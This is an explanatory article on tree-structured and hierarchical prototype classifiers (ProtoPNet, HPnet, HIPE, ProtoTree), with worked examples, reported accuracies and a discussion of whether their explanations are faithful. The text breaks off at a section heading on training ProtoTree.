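# Tree-Structured and Hierarchical Prototype Classifiers

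## Prototypes, decision trees and two meanings of "easy to follow"

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input by comparing it with examples it learned during training. Most such models work on images. Given a photograph of a bird, the model compares parts of the photograph with stored parts of other birds (a head, a wing bar, red chest feathers) and predicts a species from the similarities. Each stored part is a *prototype*, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that researchers usually show as a small region, or *patch*, of a training image.

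Prototype networks are appealing because their comparisons also serve as an explanation. An ordinary image network's only readable output is a label, whereas a prototype network can also show which part of the photograph resembled which stored part. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, found 53 papers on the approach in leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them on images.

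The standard design adds up all the similarity scores at once. Other designs arrange the prototypes in a tree or a hierarchy of classes and make a prediction through a sequence of comparisons. Their designers expect people to find a short sequence easier to follow than a long list of scores. That expectation combines two claims, that a person can work through the sequence and that the sequence actually produced the prediction, and either can be true of a tree without the other.

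### Flat prototype scoring

The tree designs depart from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested on two collections of photographs that later designs also use. Caltech's CUB-200-2011 holds 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Stanford Cars holds 16,185 photographs, typically with one class for each make, model and year. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars* (Krause, Deng and colleagues) sorts them into 197 classes, while the version distributed by TensorFlow, a software library, has 196. Both collections are hard to classify because many classes differ only in small details, which comparing parts ought to help distinguish.

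ProtoPNet starts from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over the image, turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the image. (The word *patch* covers both the region and its vector.) A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the model can measure the distance *d* between the prototype and any patch, and it converts that distance into a similarity score:

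similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Patches closer to the prototype score higher. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture. In a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954, and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

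Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. To score a species, the model multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the species with the highest total. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and at −0.5 for all others. A last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that each species' score depends mostly on its own ten prototypes. When the network recognised a red-bellied woodpecker, for instance, the similarities that went into the woodpecker total included 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. This method, which compares the input with every prototype and adds the weighted similarities for each class, is called *flat prototype scoring*.

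Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, count 2,000 local decisions for a single bird photograph. That is a fair count of what goes into the prediction, but it perhaps overstates how much a person has to read. A reader can see where the woodpecker's score came from in ten rows of its score sheet, but needs all 200 score sheets to see why it beat the other 199 species.

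Training shifts the prototypes freely, so a finished prototype may not match any part of a real image. *Projection* replaces each one with the nearest patch from the training data, so that it can be shown as a picture. In ProtoPNet, the patch must come from the same class. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues crop its source image to the smallest rectangle that contains the top five per cent of the prototype's response.

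Projection changes the model, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot flip a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the winning class leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, the smallest sufficient lead under their formula is nearly 14 points, and the woodpecker's head and wing together supplied about 11 before weighting. From these figures alone, I would guess that the theorem protects few individual predictions in practice.

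On cropped bird photographs, the finished ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of the same network's accuracy without prototypes, so projection and the other prototype components together reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Hard and soft trees

A decision tree reaches a label through a series of tests. Each internal node holds one test, whose result determines which branch to follow, and each leaf holds a prediction. The *depth* of the tree is the largest number of decisions between the root and a leaf. A full binary tree of depth 9 has 511 internal nodes and 512 leaves, but any path from the root to a leaf involves only nine decisions. In a prototype tree, the test at a node is typically a comparison with one or more prototypes.

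Under *hard routing*, the input goes down exactly one branch at each node, as in a familiar decision tree. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey combinations of trees and neural networks, point out that a hard tree cannot recover from choosing the wrong branch. It is also difficult to train in the usual way for neural networks, through many tiny adjustments, because a tiny adjustment to a prototype usually leaves the input on the same branch and so gives training no signal. *Soft routing* avoids both problems by sending the input down every branch at once, each branch with a weight between 0 and 1.

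In an invented two-level tree, the root compares a photograph with a prototype of a red chest. The similarity is 0.6, so the "present" branch gets a weight of 0.6 and the "absent" branch gets 0.4. The next node on the "present" side tests for a black wing (0.55 present, 0.45 absent), and the one on the "absent" side tests for a black face (0.9 present, 0.1 absent). Multiplying the weights from the root to a leaf gives that leaf's *path probability*.

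| Leaf | Branch weights | Path probability | Prediction at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 | tanager 0.9, cardinal 0.1 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 | cardinal 1.0 |
| No red chest, black face | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | crow 0.8, cardinal 0.2 |
| No red chest, no black face | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | sparrow 1.0 |

A soft tree averages the four leaf predictions, weighting each by its path probability. The cardinal gets 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.375. The tanager gets 0.297, the crow 0.288 and the sparrow 0.04, so the tree predicts a cardinal.

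Suppose we want to show a user a single path. Taking the heavier branch at each node leads to the first leaf, which predicts tanager. Picking the leaf with the highest path probability leads to the third, which predicts crow. Neither matches the full tree's prediction of cardinal. The example uses weights close to the middle to produce this disagreement. If the red chest and the black wing each scored 0.95, the first leaf alone would hold about 0.90 of the total weight and all three methods would predict tanager.

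Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, faced this choice with trees trained to imitate a neural network. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate than using the most likely leaf. But an explanation of the average has to include every node, and the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 nodes, compared with 8 on a single path. They therefore predicted from the most likely leaf, so the displayed path determines the output.

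### Trees of parts and trees of classes

Papers on prototypes use "hierarchical" for two different structures. In a *learned tree*, such as the ProtoTree of Nauta and colleagues, training finds the splits, which need not match any grouping of the classes that a person would recognise. The birds on the "red chest" side of a node may have nothing else in common. In a *taxonomy tree*, people supply the grouping in advance and the model attaches prototypes to each level. For example, the model in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) classifies a monkey as an animal, then a primate, then a capuchin.

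Taxonomy trees and soft learned trees are easy to confuse because both multiply probabilities along each path from the root. If a taxonomy tree gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for animal, 0.8 for primate given animal, and 0.5 for capuchin given primate, the probability for capuchin is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. That is the model's entire probability for the class, because only one path leads to capuchin. In a soft learned tree, several leaves can contribute to the probability of the same class, as three did for the cardinal, and the total is the sum of their contributions.

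The difference also matters when a prediction goes wrong or a user wants to stop early. Halfway down a taxonomy tree, the user still has a usable answer, such as "primate", whereas at the same point in a learned tree they have only a list of parts that the photograph seems to have or lack. But someone has to provide the taxonomy, and each step is still a small flat scoring among sibling classes, with several prototypes to read.

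### Can a person follow it, and is it true?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that simulatability in trees can be measured by the size of the whole model or by the length of the path that one input takes. In flat scoring the two are the same, because all 2,000 prototypes contribute to the classification of every bird. In a hard tree they differ, because an input meets only the nodes on its own path. With soft routing they are the same again, because every node takes part in every prediction. The usual argument for trees, that a person need only read one path, therefore applies only to hard trees and to soft trees that behave almost like hard ones.

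Hard trees are not always easy to follow. Lipton thinks that a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which is reasonable when a node holds a test like "blood pressure over 150". A prototype node instead compares two vectors from a deep network, and no one can compute the distance between them by eye, so no prototype network of any depth is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense. The person has to judge from pictures whether the parts match, and as Elhadri and colleagues observe, the match does not show whether colour, shape or texture was responsible.

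Researchers can test a weaker version through forward simulation, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes. People see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's output without access to the model. Only an experiment with people can show how well they do.

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it shows what actually produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to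 do with how the classifier works. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without scrutiny, and designers often apply it to prototype networks. Chen and colleagues, for example, argue that ProtoPNet uses its explanations to classify and does not construct them afterwards. This is correct for the scoring stage, where the model computes class scores from the similarities and weights on the score sheet. But the rectangle cut from a training image may not show what the prototype vector responds to, and one path through a soft tree may not show what the whole tree did.

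For that last problem researchers often report *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which a simplified version of a model gives the same label as the full model. A hard version of a soft tree with a fidelity of 0.99 changes the label for one input in a hundred. Fidelity is useful to know but weaker than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the invented tree shows how this can fail. If the crow and cardinal values in the third leaf are swapped, so that it reads cardinal 0.8 and crow 0.2, the full tree still predicts a cardinal, now with 0.591. The most likely leaf also predicts a cardinal, so the labels match. Yet the displayed path would be "no red chest, black face", while slightly more than half of the cardinal's total came from the leaves on the red-chest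 side.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, but there is no settled way to measure the degree. In work on explaining language models, researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Soft trees are easier than most cases because anyone can read off the path probability of the displayed leaf. At 0.99, the displayed path accounts for nearly all of the calculation, while at 0.36, as in the invented tree, other paths account for most of it.

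## HPnet and HIPE: prototypes at every level of a known taxonomy

HPnet (hierarchical prototype network), by Hase and colleagues, was the earliest model to arrange prototypes in a hierarchy. It extends ProtoPNet with a taxonomy tree of broad and narrow classes. *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (Gulshad, Long and van Noord, 2023) applies a similar idea to video with a model called HIPE (Hierarchical Prototype Explainer). Both models can show why an input belongs to a broad class as well as to a narrow one. Neither sends the input down a single branch, so they don't work through the levels one after another.

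Hase and colleagues wanted the broad classes for practical reasons. Someone who cannot tell from a photograph whether an object is a pistol or an assault rifle may only need to know that it is a gun. The evidence also differs by level, since wheels help show that an ambulance is a motor vehicle and a siren helps show that it is an ambulance. When the model misclassifies a picture, the user can look for the level where the error occurred.

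### One prototype layer for each parent class

HPnet is built on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Hase and colleagues replaced its final classification layers with two small layers that shorten each patch vector from 512 numbers to 32, each between 0 and 1. The whole tree uses the single grid of patch vectors that these layers produce.

Every class that has subclasses is a parent, and each parent gets its own *prototype layer* with eight prototypes for each of its children. In their experiment the vehicle class has three children (ambulance, pickup and sports car), so its layer holds 24 prototypes. The root has a separate layer, which distinguishes vehicles from animals, weapons and everyday objects. For each prototype, the model scores the closest patch with a trivially altered version of ProtoPNet's formula:

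similarity = log(1 + 1/(*d*² + ε))

Here *d* is again the distance. If we ignore the tiny constant ε, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give scores of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.62.

Each node then applies flat scoring, which gives one total per child. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities by raising *e* to each total and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vehicle node's totals were 6 for ambulance, 4 for pickup and 3 for sports car, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These probabilities assume that the object is a vehicle, so the model multiplies them by the root's probability for vehicle to get overall probabilities. If the root's probability for vehicle were 0.95, the overall probability of an ambulance would be about 0.80.

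Each node in HPnet is a small ProtoPNet, and only the order of the classification decisions follows the tree. With a one-level taxonomy, HPnet reduces exactly to ProtoPNet.

The tree reduces some of the reading needed to explain a prediction. To see why a flat model with 15 classes scored ambulance highest, a person has to check the score sheets of 14 rival classes. With HPnet, they check two rivals at the vehicle node and a few more at the root. But HPnet has more prototypes in total, because the 15 narrow classes keep their own and every broad class adds eight.

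Hase and colleagues describe the prototypes as *conditional*. An ambulance prototype serves only to tell ambulances from other vehicles, such as pickups and sports cars, and the vehicle node sees only images of vehicles during training. One ambulance prototype in their experiment responded to text, or perhaps to any dark lines on a light background, and also responded strongly to some pictures of wine bottles and assault rifles. In a flat model, that could raise a wine bottle's ambulance score. In HPnet it may do no harm, because the root should already have given the bottle a very low probability of being a vehicle. For the same reason, an explanation of how the model recognizes ambulances has to include the vehicle prototypes one level up, since the ambulance prototypes alone are misleading.

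Only one path leads to each class, but the levels HPnet displays can still mislead a user. HPnet chooses the narrow class with the largest product of probabilities along its path, and that class may not belong to the most likely broad class. Suppose the root assigns 0.55 to vehicle and 0.45 to animal. If the vehicle node splits 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best vehicle class gets 0.22. If the animal node assigns 0.9 to panda, panda gets 0.405 and is chosen. The user would then see "vehicle" at the first level and "panda" at the second. With three subclasses under the leading broad class, this can happen only when the root assigns that class less than 0.75, so it should affect only images that are hard to classify at the root.

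### Training

Training minimises a sum over all parent classes:

loss = Σ (cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clust + λ₂ · Sep + λ₃ · Reg)

The λs are constants that set the weight of each term. *Cross-entropy* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the node gives to the correct child, so it is small when that probability is close to 1. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, training on the sum of the cross-entropies along the path is the same as training on the cross-entropy of the final narrow class. For a capuchin with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 down the path, the three terms are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to 1.02. This is also the negative logarithm of 0.36, the product of the three probabilities.

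*Clust* (clustering) is the sum, over all images, of the smallest squared distance from the image to any prototype of the correct child. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every ambulance close to an ambulance prototype. *Sep* (separation) is minus the same sum computed with the prototypes of the wrong siblings, so training pushes those prototypes away. *Reg* (regularisation) shrinks the score weights, and its penalty on the weights of other classes' prototypes drives many of those weights to exactly zero.

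Clustering requires an image to be near only one of its class's eight prototypes, so a broad class can use one prototype for each of its subclasses instead of features that they share. Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *What Do You See in Common?*.

The first main stage of training lasts 5 epochs (passes through the training images) and adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, while the score weights stay at ProtoPNet's starting values. The second lasts 45 epochs and adjusts everything. Every five epochs, training projects each prototype onto a patch from its own class, so a "vehicle" prototype can come from any vehicle but an "ambulance" prototype must come from an ambulance. After each projection, a short stage tunes only the score weights. Two prototypes can land on the same patch, so a class with eight prototypes may have fewer than eight different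 patches to illustrate it.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Hase and colleagues arranged 15 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in a taxonomy by hand. They kept another 15 classes that fall under the same broad classes, such as cab, forklift, tractor and mountain bike for vehicles, out of the image model's training. This meant training VGG-16 from scratch, because the usual pretrained version has already learned from all of ImageNet. They also added images of random noise to the training data and trained the models to spread their probability evenly over the classes for those images.

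The HPnet paper compares its model with VGG-16 and with a flat version of the same model. The table gives percentages averaged over five trained models of each kind.

| Model | Narrow class, known classes | Broad class, known classes | Broad class, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.19 | 92.83 | 62.31 |
| Flat prototype version | 81.60 | 92.56 | 60.17 |
| HPnet | 82.61 | 93.57 | 62.16 |

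HPnet did as well as VGG-16 on average. Its 0.42-point lead on narrow classes is well within VGG-16's 95% confidence interval of ±1.53 points. HPnet leads the flat version by 1.0 or 1.9 points, depending on whether the flat version scored 81.60% or, as the paper's appendix reports, 80.67%. Hase and colleagues started every prototype model from their best VGG-16, which scored 84.93%. Compared with that model, the prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.32 points.

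The last column measures whether HPnet can label a forklift "vehicle" when its training data included no forklifts. HPnet's accuracy of 62.16% is far above the roughly 17% expected from guessing. But VGG-16 did equally well without any hierarchy in its training. Hase and colleagues added up its probabilities for ambulance, pickup and sports car to get a probability for vehicle. HPnet adds prototypes for "vehicle" itself, so a person can see the evidence for the broad class directly.

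For each prototype, Hase and colleagues found the five closest patches and counted how many came from images of the prototype's own class. On test images, 79.24% did, so about one in five came from the wrong class. Some prototypes were easy to interpret. The nearest neighbours of one vehicle prototype were wheels and wheel arches, on both pickups and sports cars, which is the kind of shared feature that a prototype for a broad class should capture.

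### Unseen kinds of object

HPnet also has a *novel-class detector* for each parent class, so that it can label a forklift as an unknown kind of vehicle and not just as a vehicle. The vehicle detector estimates the probability that a vehicle is not an ambulance, a pickup or a sports car. The model multiplies this by the root's probability for vehicle to get the probability of "novel vehicle".

Hase and colleagues tried three kinds of detector, all using scores that HPnet had already computed. With the noise images in training, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) was right 73.72% of the time. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two groups, reached 73.94%. Calling an object novel when its highest class probability was low reached 51.22%, which is little better than chance because half of the test images were novel.

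The logistic regression needs examples of novel objects to learn from. For vehicles, Hase and colleagues trained it on three of the four unseen kinds and tested it on the fourth, then rotated. Training on tractors and cabs gives the detector some information about what unfamiliar vehicles look like, but someone using the model on a truly new problem may not have such examples. The explanation is also less complete at this step, because no prototype represents "a new kind of vehicle". A person sees the scores for the familiar kinds and has to trust the detector when it classifies the object as new.

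### A forklift and a revolver

The paper's main worked example is a forklift. HPnet gave it a probability of 0.999 of being a vehicle, and the strongest evidence was a wheel prototype. The top four prototypes supplied 74% of the vehicle *logit* (the score before the softmax). The explanation displays only those four, so a reader sees most of the evidence but not the remaining 26%. The detector then gave the forklift a probability of about 0.76 of being a novel vehicle.

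The forklift example is a favourable case. The model labelled only 61% of unseen forklifts as vehicles, and the detector separated familiar from novel vehicles 69% of the time.

An example in the appendix went wrong. HPnet classified a revolver as an everyday object with a probability of 0.992. The rows that led to the answer were:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution to "everyday object" |
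|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 1.61 | 1.88 | 3.04 |
| Second | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| Third | 1.50 | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Fourth | 1.28 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The fourth prototype matched the revolver almost as well as the others but had almost no effect on the result. Someone who saw only the pictures and heat maps would greatly overestimate its importance, so the weights need to be shown too.

Because the model multiplies probabilities down the tree, it could not correct its mistake at the root. It gave "everyday object" a probability of 0.992, which left at most 0.008 for all the weapon subclasses together, however strongly the picture matched a weapon prototype further down. Hase and colleagues suggest that a developer could look at the nearest neighbours of the misleading prototypes and decide what extra training images to collect. That is a reasonable use of the display, although they did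 not try it. The developer would also need the score sheet for "weapon" to see why it scored so low, but there are few sheets to read at the root. The model labelled 53% of the unseen revolvers as weapons.

### What HPnet leaves untested

Hase and colleagues conclude that their explanations are "much richer, leading to dramatically improved interpretability", but they did not test this on people. The explanations are richer by construction, since HPnet has prototypes at more levels than ProtoPNet. They may not be easier to understand, though, because three sets of score sheets could as easily be harder to follow than one. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) did run human evaluations of a two-level model in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their model explains predictions with verbal concepts instead of prototypes, and they reported that its explanations were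 more interpretable and accurate than those of an existing single-level model.

It is unclear how well HPnet scales to larger taxonomies. Hase and colleagues' taxonomy has 15 narrow classes, and Manogaran and colleagues later trained HPnet on much larger trees from evolutionary biology. On 190 bird species, HPnet reached 36.18% accuracy, compared with 75.80% for ProtoPNet. It reached 77.51% on 38 species of fish, but only 5.85% on 113 species of spider and 6.38% on 41 species of turtle, despite what Manogaran and colleagues describe as extensive tuning.

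Some of this probably comes from the chain of decisions. The bird tree has 184 internal nodes for 190 species, so it is almost binary, and even if it were perfectly balanced, each path would have about eight decisions. If each decision were right 88% of the time and the errors were independent, all eight would be right only 36% of the time. But the chain cannot be the whole explanation, because Manogaran and colleagues' model multiplies probabilities down the same tree and does much better on the birds. They also ran HPnet as a competitor to their own method, and its original developers might have got better results from it. The safest reading is that the 2019 result on 15 classes does not carry over to a deep taxonomy without further work.

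### Hyperbolic space

HIPE represents the taxonomy as points in a curved space, placed so that related actions lie close together. Unlike HPnet, it has no separate classifier at each parent.

The space is curved because the outer levels of a large tree become crowded in ordinary flat space. In a tree where every node has two children, ten more levels multiply the number of leaves by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet of paper only quadruples its area. In *hyperbolic space*, the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its diameter, as Mettes, Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hyperbolic Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. This matches the way the number of leaves in a tree grows with its depth.

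HIPE uses a version called the *Poincaré ball*. Every point lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between points *p* and *q* is

distance = arcosh(1 + 2|*p* − *q*|² / ((1 − |*p*|²)(1 − |*q*|²)))

Here |*p*| is the ordinary distance of *p* from the centre, and arcosh grows roughly like a logarithm. As a point approaches the edge, 1 − |*p*|² approaches zero and distances grow without limit. A point halfway to the edge is 1.10 from the centre, and a point nine-tenths of the way is 2.94.

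Two points that are both nine-tenths of the way out from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 5.20 apart. The route through the centre is 5.89, so the direct route is 88% as long, compared with 71% in flat space. The two routes become more nearly equal in length as the points move towards the edge. This resembles a family tree, where the only way from one cousin to another is through a common ancestor. A good layout therefore puts the root near the centre and the leaves near the edge, as *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality* (2023) describes.

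### How HIPE classifies a video

Gulshad and colleagues first lay out the taxonomy, before the model sees any video. They give each action, parent and grandparent class a point in the ball. An optimisation procedure pulls each class towards its parent and pushes it away from unrelated classes, and a second term keeps different branches apart. The result is a fixed set of class points, which I will call *templates* to keep them separate from the prototypes. (Papers on hyperbolic learning often call the class points prototypes as well.)

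The video side of HIPE is much like ProtoPNet. A three-dimensional convolutional network, pre-trained on another video collection, turns a clip into a grid of patches. Each patch covers a region of the picture over a short stretch of time, so a prototype can represent a movement as well as a shape. HIPE has prototypes for action classes, their parents and their grandparents, and scores them with ProtoPNet's similarity formula. In training, it uses clustering and separation terms similar to ProtoPNet's and projects each prototype onto a patch from a video of its own class every ten epochs.

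These patch comparisons use ordinary distance, and hyperbolic space is used only afterwards. One layer combines the similarities for prototypes at every level into a single vector *h*. HIPE then keeps the direction of *h* but changes its length from |*h*| to tanh |*h*|, which is always less than 1, so the video is placed inside the ball. A vector of length 0.5 gets length 0.46, and one of length 3 gets 0.995. The model computes the hyperbolic distance from this point to each action's template and predicts the action with the nearest one. For example, if three actions were at distances of 1, 2 and 4, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

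HIPE explains its predictions at several levels of the taxonomy without routing the input. To explain a clip of someone using a hair dryer, it shows prototypes for "human-object interaction", "self-grooming" and "blow dry". The model combines all of them in one step, though a person may read them as a sequence that narrows down the answer.

This weakens the explanation in two ways. First, HIPE's prototypes don't make separate contributions that add up to the answer. Its weights produce coordinates in the ball, and one prototype's effect on a class depends on where all the others place the video. In ProtoPNet and HPnet, a row such as "1.61 × 1.88 = 3.04" shows exactly how much a prototype added to a class. Second, HIPE's combining layer can give the parent and grandparent prototypes very small weights. The clustering term would still keep them close to real patches, so the display would look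 the same even if they had almost no influence on the prediction. In HPnet, the root's prototypes alone determine the probability of "vehicle", which multiplies the probability of every class below it.

### What the video experiments measured

Gulshad and colleagues tested HIPE on two video datasets. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos of 101 actions, which they grouped into 20 parent classes and 5 grandparent classes. ActivityNet has 14,950 longer videos of 200 actions, in 38 parent classes and 6 grandparent classes. They compared HIPE with a video version of ProtoPNet and with two networks that have no prototypes, one ordinary and one that uses hyperbolic templates.

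A prediction counted as correct at the parent level if the predicted action shared a parent with the true one, and at the grandparent level if they shared a grandparent. The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly at each level.

| Model | UCF-101: action | Parent | Grandparent | ActivityNet: action | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.34 | 89.73 | 93.62 | 49.99 | 51.59 | 63.88 |
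| Hyperbolic network | 82.64 | 89.99 | 93.28 | 49.95 | 52.03 | 65.44 |
| ProtoPNet, 10 prototypes per class | 78.30 | 85.92 | 90.98 | 46.06 | 47.74 | 61.67 |
| HIPE, 5 per class | 79.45 | 88.88 | 92.73 | 45.67 | 48.72 | 62.84 |
| HIPE, 10 per class | 80.40 | 89.30 | 93.02 | 46.26 | 48.93 | 62.97 |

On UCF-101, ProtoPNet scored five points below the ordinary network, and HIPE recovered about two of them. On ActivityNet, HIPE and ProtoPNet differed by 0.20 points on actions, which is too small to mean much. Taking a majority vote over all the clips in a video raised every score. With voting, HIPE reached 86.22% on UCF-101 against ProtoPNet's 84.48%, and the two were nearly equal on ActivityNet, at 66.48% and 66.46%.

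The main argument for several levels is that the broad explanation stays useful when the narrow one is wrong. Gulshad and colleagues show a video of a cyclist in which HIPE mislabelled two of the six clips, one as horse riding and one as horse racing. The matching prototypes in those clips showed grass and barrier bars, not tyres and handlebars. The parent class "riding sports" and the grandparent class "sports" were correct in all six clips. In another video the model mistook skiing for indoor rock climbing, but the parent "strenuous sports" and the grandparent "body motion" were still correct.

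The table shows how often the models got the parent class right when they got the action wrong. On UCF-101, HIPE with ten prototypes misclassified 19.6% of clips, and 45% of those mistakes had the right parent. ProtoPNet had the right parent in 35% of its mistakes, so the hierarchy did make mistakes milder. On ActivityNet, HIPE had the right parent in only 5% of its mistakes and the right grandparent in 31%. When the action is wrong there, the parent explanation is nearly always wrong too. Even a correct parent explains little when it is as broad as "body motion".

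Gulshad and colleagues say they verified the faithfulness of the method by reducing the loss of accuracy that prototypes usually cause, but accuracy does not measure faithfulness. A more direct test would set the parent and grandparent similarities to zero and count how many predictions change. They report neither this test nor one with people, so the evidence for the explanations is a set of examples.

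Their comparison also cannot show that the curved space helped, because HIPE differs from ProtoPNet in both its geometry and its extra prototypes. Results from the two networks without prototypes suggest that the geometry alone does little for accuracy on UCF-101, where the hyperbolic network was slightly worse on actions. Flo (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, compared the geometries more directly, using classes arranged in a tree and otherwise matched models. The hyperbolic prototypes recovered the local structure of the tree substantially better than the ordinary ones. This supports using hyperbolic space if the layout of the classes matters, but it doesn't show that people find the explanations clearer.

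### Who supplies the taxonomy

HPnet and HIPE both depend on a predefined hierarchy, which affects what their explanations can show. Skiing and indoor rock climbing count as near neighbours only because the taxonomy puts both under "strenuous sports". Members of some broad classes may share no visible feature. Xie and colleagues included classes like "dog" but left out "animal", because what unites animals (being alive, breathing) is hard to see in a picture. HPnet does have prototypes for "animal", and they may have to represent several unrelated kinds of animal.

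Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*, do not need a supplied hierarchy. They fit a binary tree of 2,047 clusters to unlabelled images and use labels only afterwards, to identify the classes in each cluster. The method beat earlier ones on most of their tests, but it assumes fairly balanced splits, and its clusters follow visual similarity closely enough that one group of cars also included ostriches.

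## ProtoTree: a binary tree with one prototype at each node

ProtoTree also needs no supplied taxonomy and learns its tree from labelled images. Nauta and colleagues place one prototype at each internal node of a binary tree. The input goes right to the extent that the prototype appears somewhere in the image, and left to the extent that it doesn't. They compare this to the board game *Guess Who?*, in which a player narrows down a set of faces with yes-or-no questions. The comparison fits a hard tree best, since ProtoTree trains with soft routing, where the answer at every node is partly yes and partly no.

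### From a photograph to a prediction

ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, produces the same 7 by 7 grid of patches as in ProtoPNet, with 2,048 numbers in each patch. One added layer shortens each patch vector to 256 numbers for birds, or 128 for cars, and keeps every number between 0 and 1. At each node, the model measures the straight-line distance from the prototype to all 49 patches and keeps the smallest, *d*. The branch weights are:

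right ("present") = exp(−*d*)

left ("absent") = 1 − exp(−*d*)

The exponential always lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used as a probability, unlike ProtoPNet's similarity scores, which can be well above 1. A patch identical to the prototype gives a weight of 1 on the right branch, a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90, a distance of 1 gives 0.37, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05.

The two branches get equal weight when the nearest patch is at a distance of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the prototype, so a right weight above 0.5 means that some patch is closer than that. This requirement is strict because two vectors of 256 numbers between 0 and 1 can be as much as 16 apart, and to stay within 0.69 they must differ by only about 0.04 in a typical position. A prototype therefore counts as "present" only if some patch in the image nearly matches it, and as "absent" otherwise.

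Each leaf stores one number per class, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The tree then averages the leaves' probabilities, weighting each leaf by its path probability, as soft trees do.

Suppose a small tree has three nodes, based on the paper's illustration of a Scarlet Tanager, a bird with a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. In one photograph, the closest patches lie 0.05 from the red-chest prototype, 0.10 from the black-wing prototype and 3.0 from the eye-stripe prototype. The weights on the right branches are then 0.951, 0.905 and 0.050. Each leaf assigns a probability of 0.97 to its main class and 0.01 to each of the other three.

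| Leaf | Branch weights | Path probability | Main class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red chest | 0.049 | 0.05 | sparrow |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.951 × 0.095 | 0.09 | cardinal |
| Red chest, black wing, eye stripe | 0.951 × 0.905 × 0.050 | 0.04 | flycatcher |
| Red chest, black wing, no eye stripe | 0.951 × 0.905 × 0.950 | 0.82 | tanager |

The tanager gets 0.795 in total, nearly all from the last leaf, and the cardinal is second with 0.10. The missing eye stripe is part of the evidence, because without the third node the tree could not distinguish the tanager from the flycatcher. ProtoPNet makes little use of absent parts, because its negative weights end up close to zero.

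If the chest is in shadow and its closest patch lies 0.8 from the prototype instead of 0.05, the right weight at the root falls to 0.45. The path probability of the tanager leaf drops to 0.39, the leaf for "no red chest" rises to 0.55, and the tree predicts a sparrow. As with HPnet's revolver, strong matches further down cannot correct a mistake at the root. In ProtoPNet, a weak chest match would lower the tanager's total by a few points, and a strong wing match could make up for it.

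### Training the network and the prototypes

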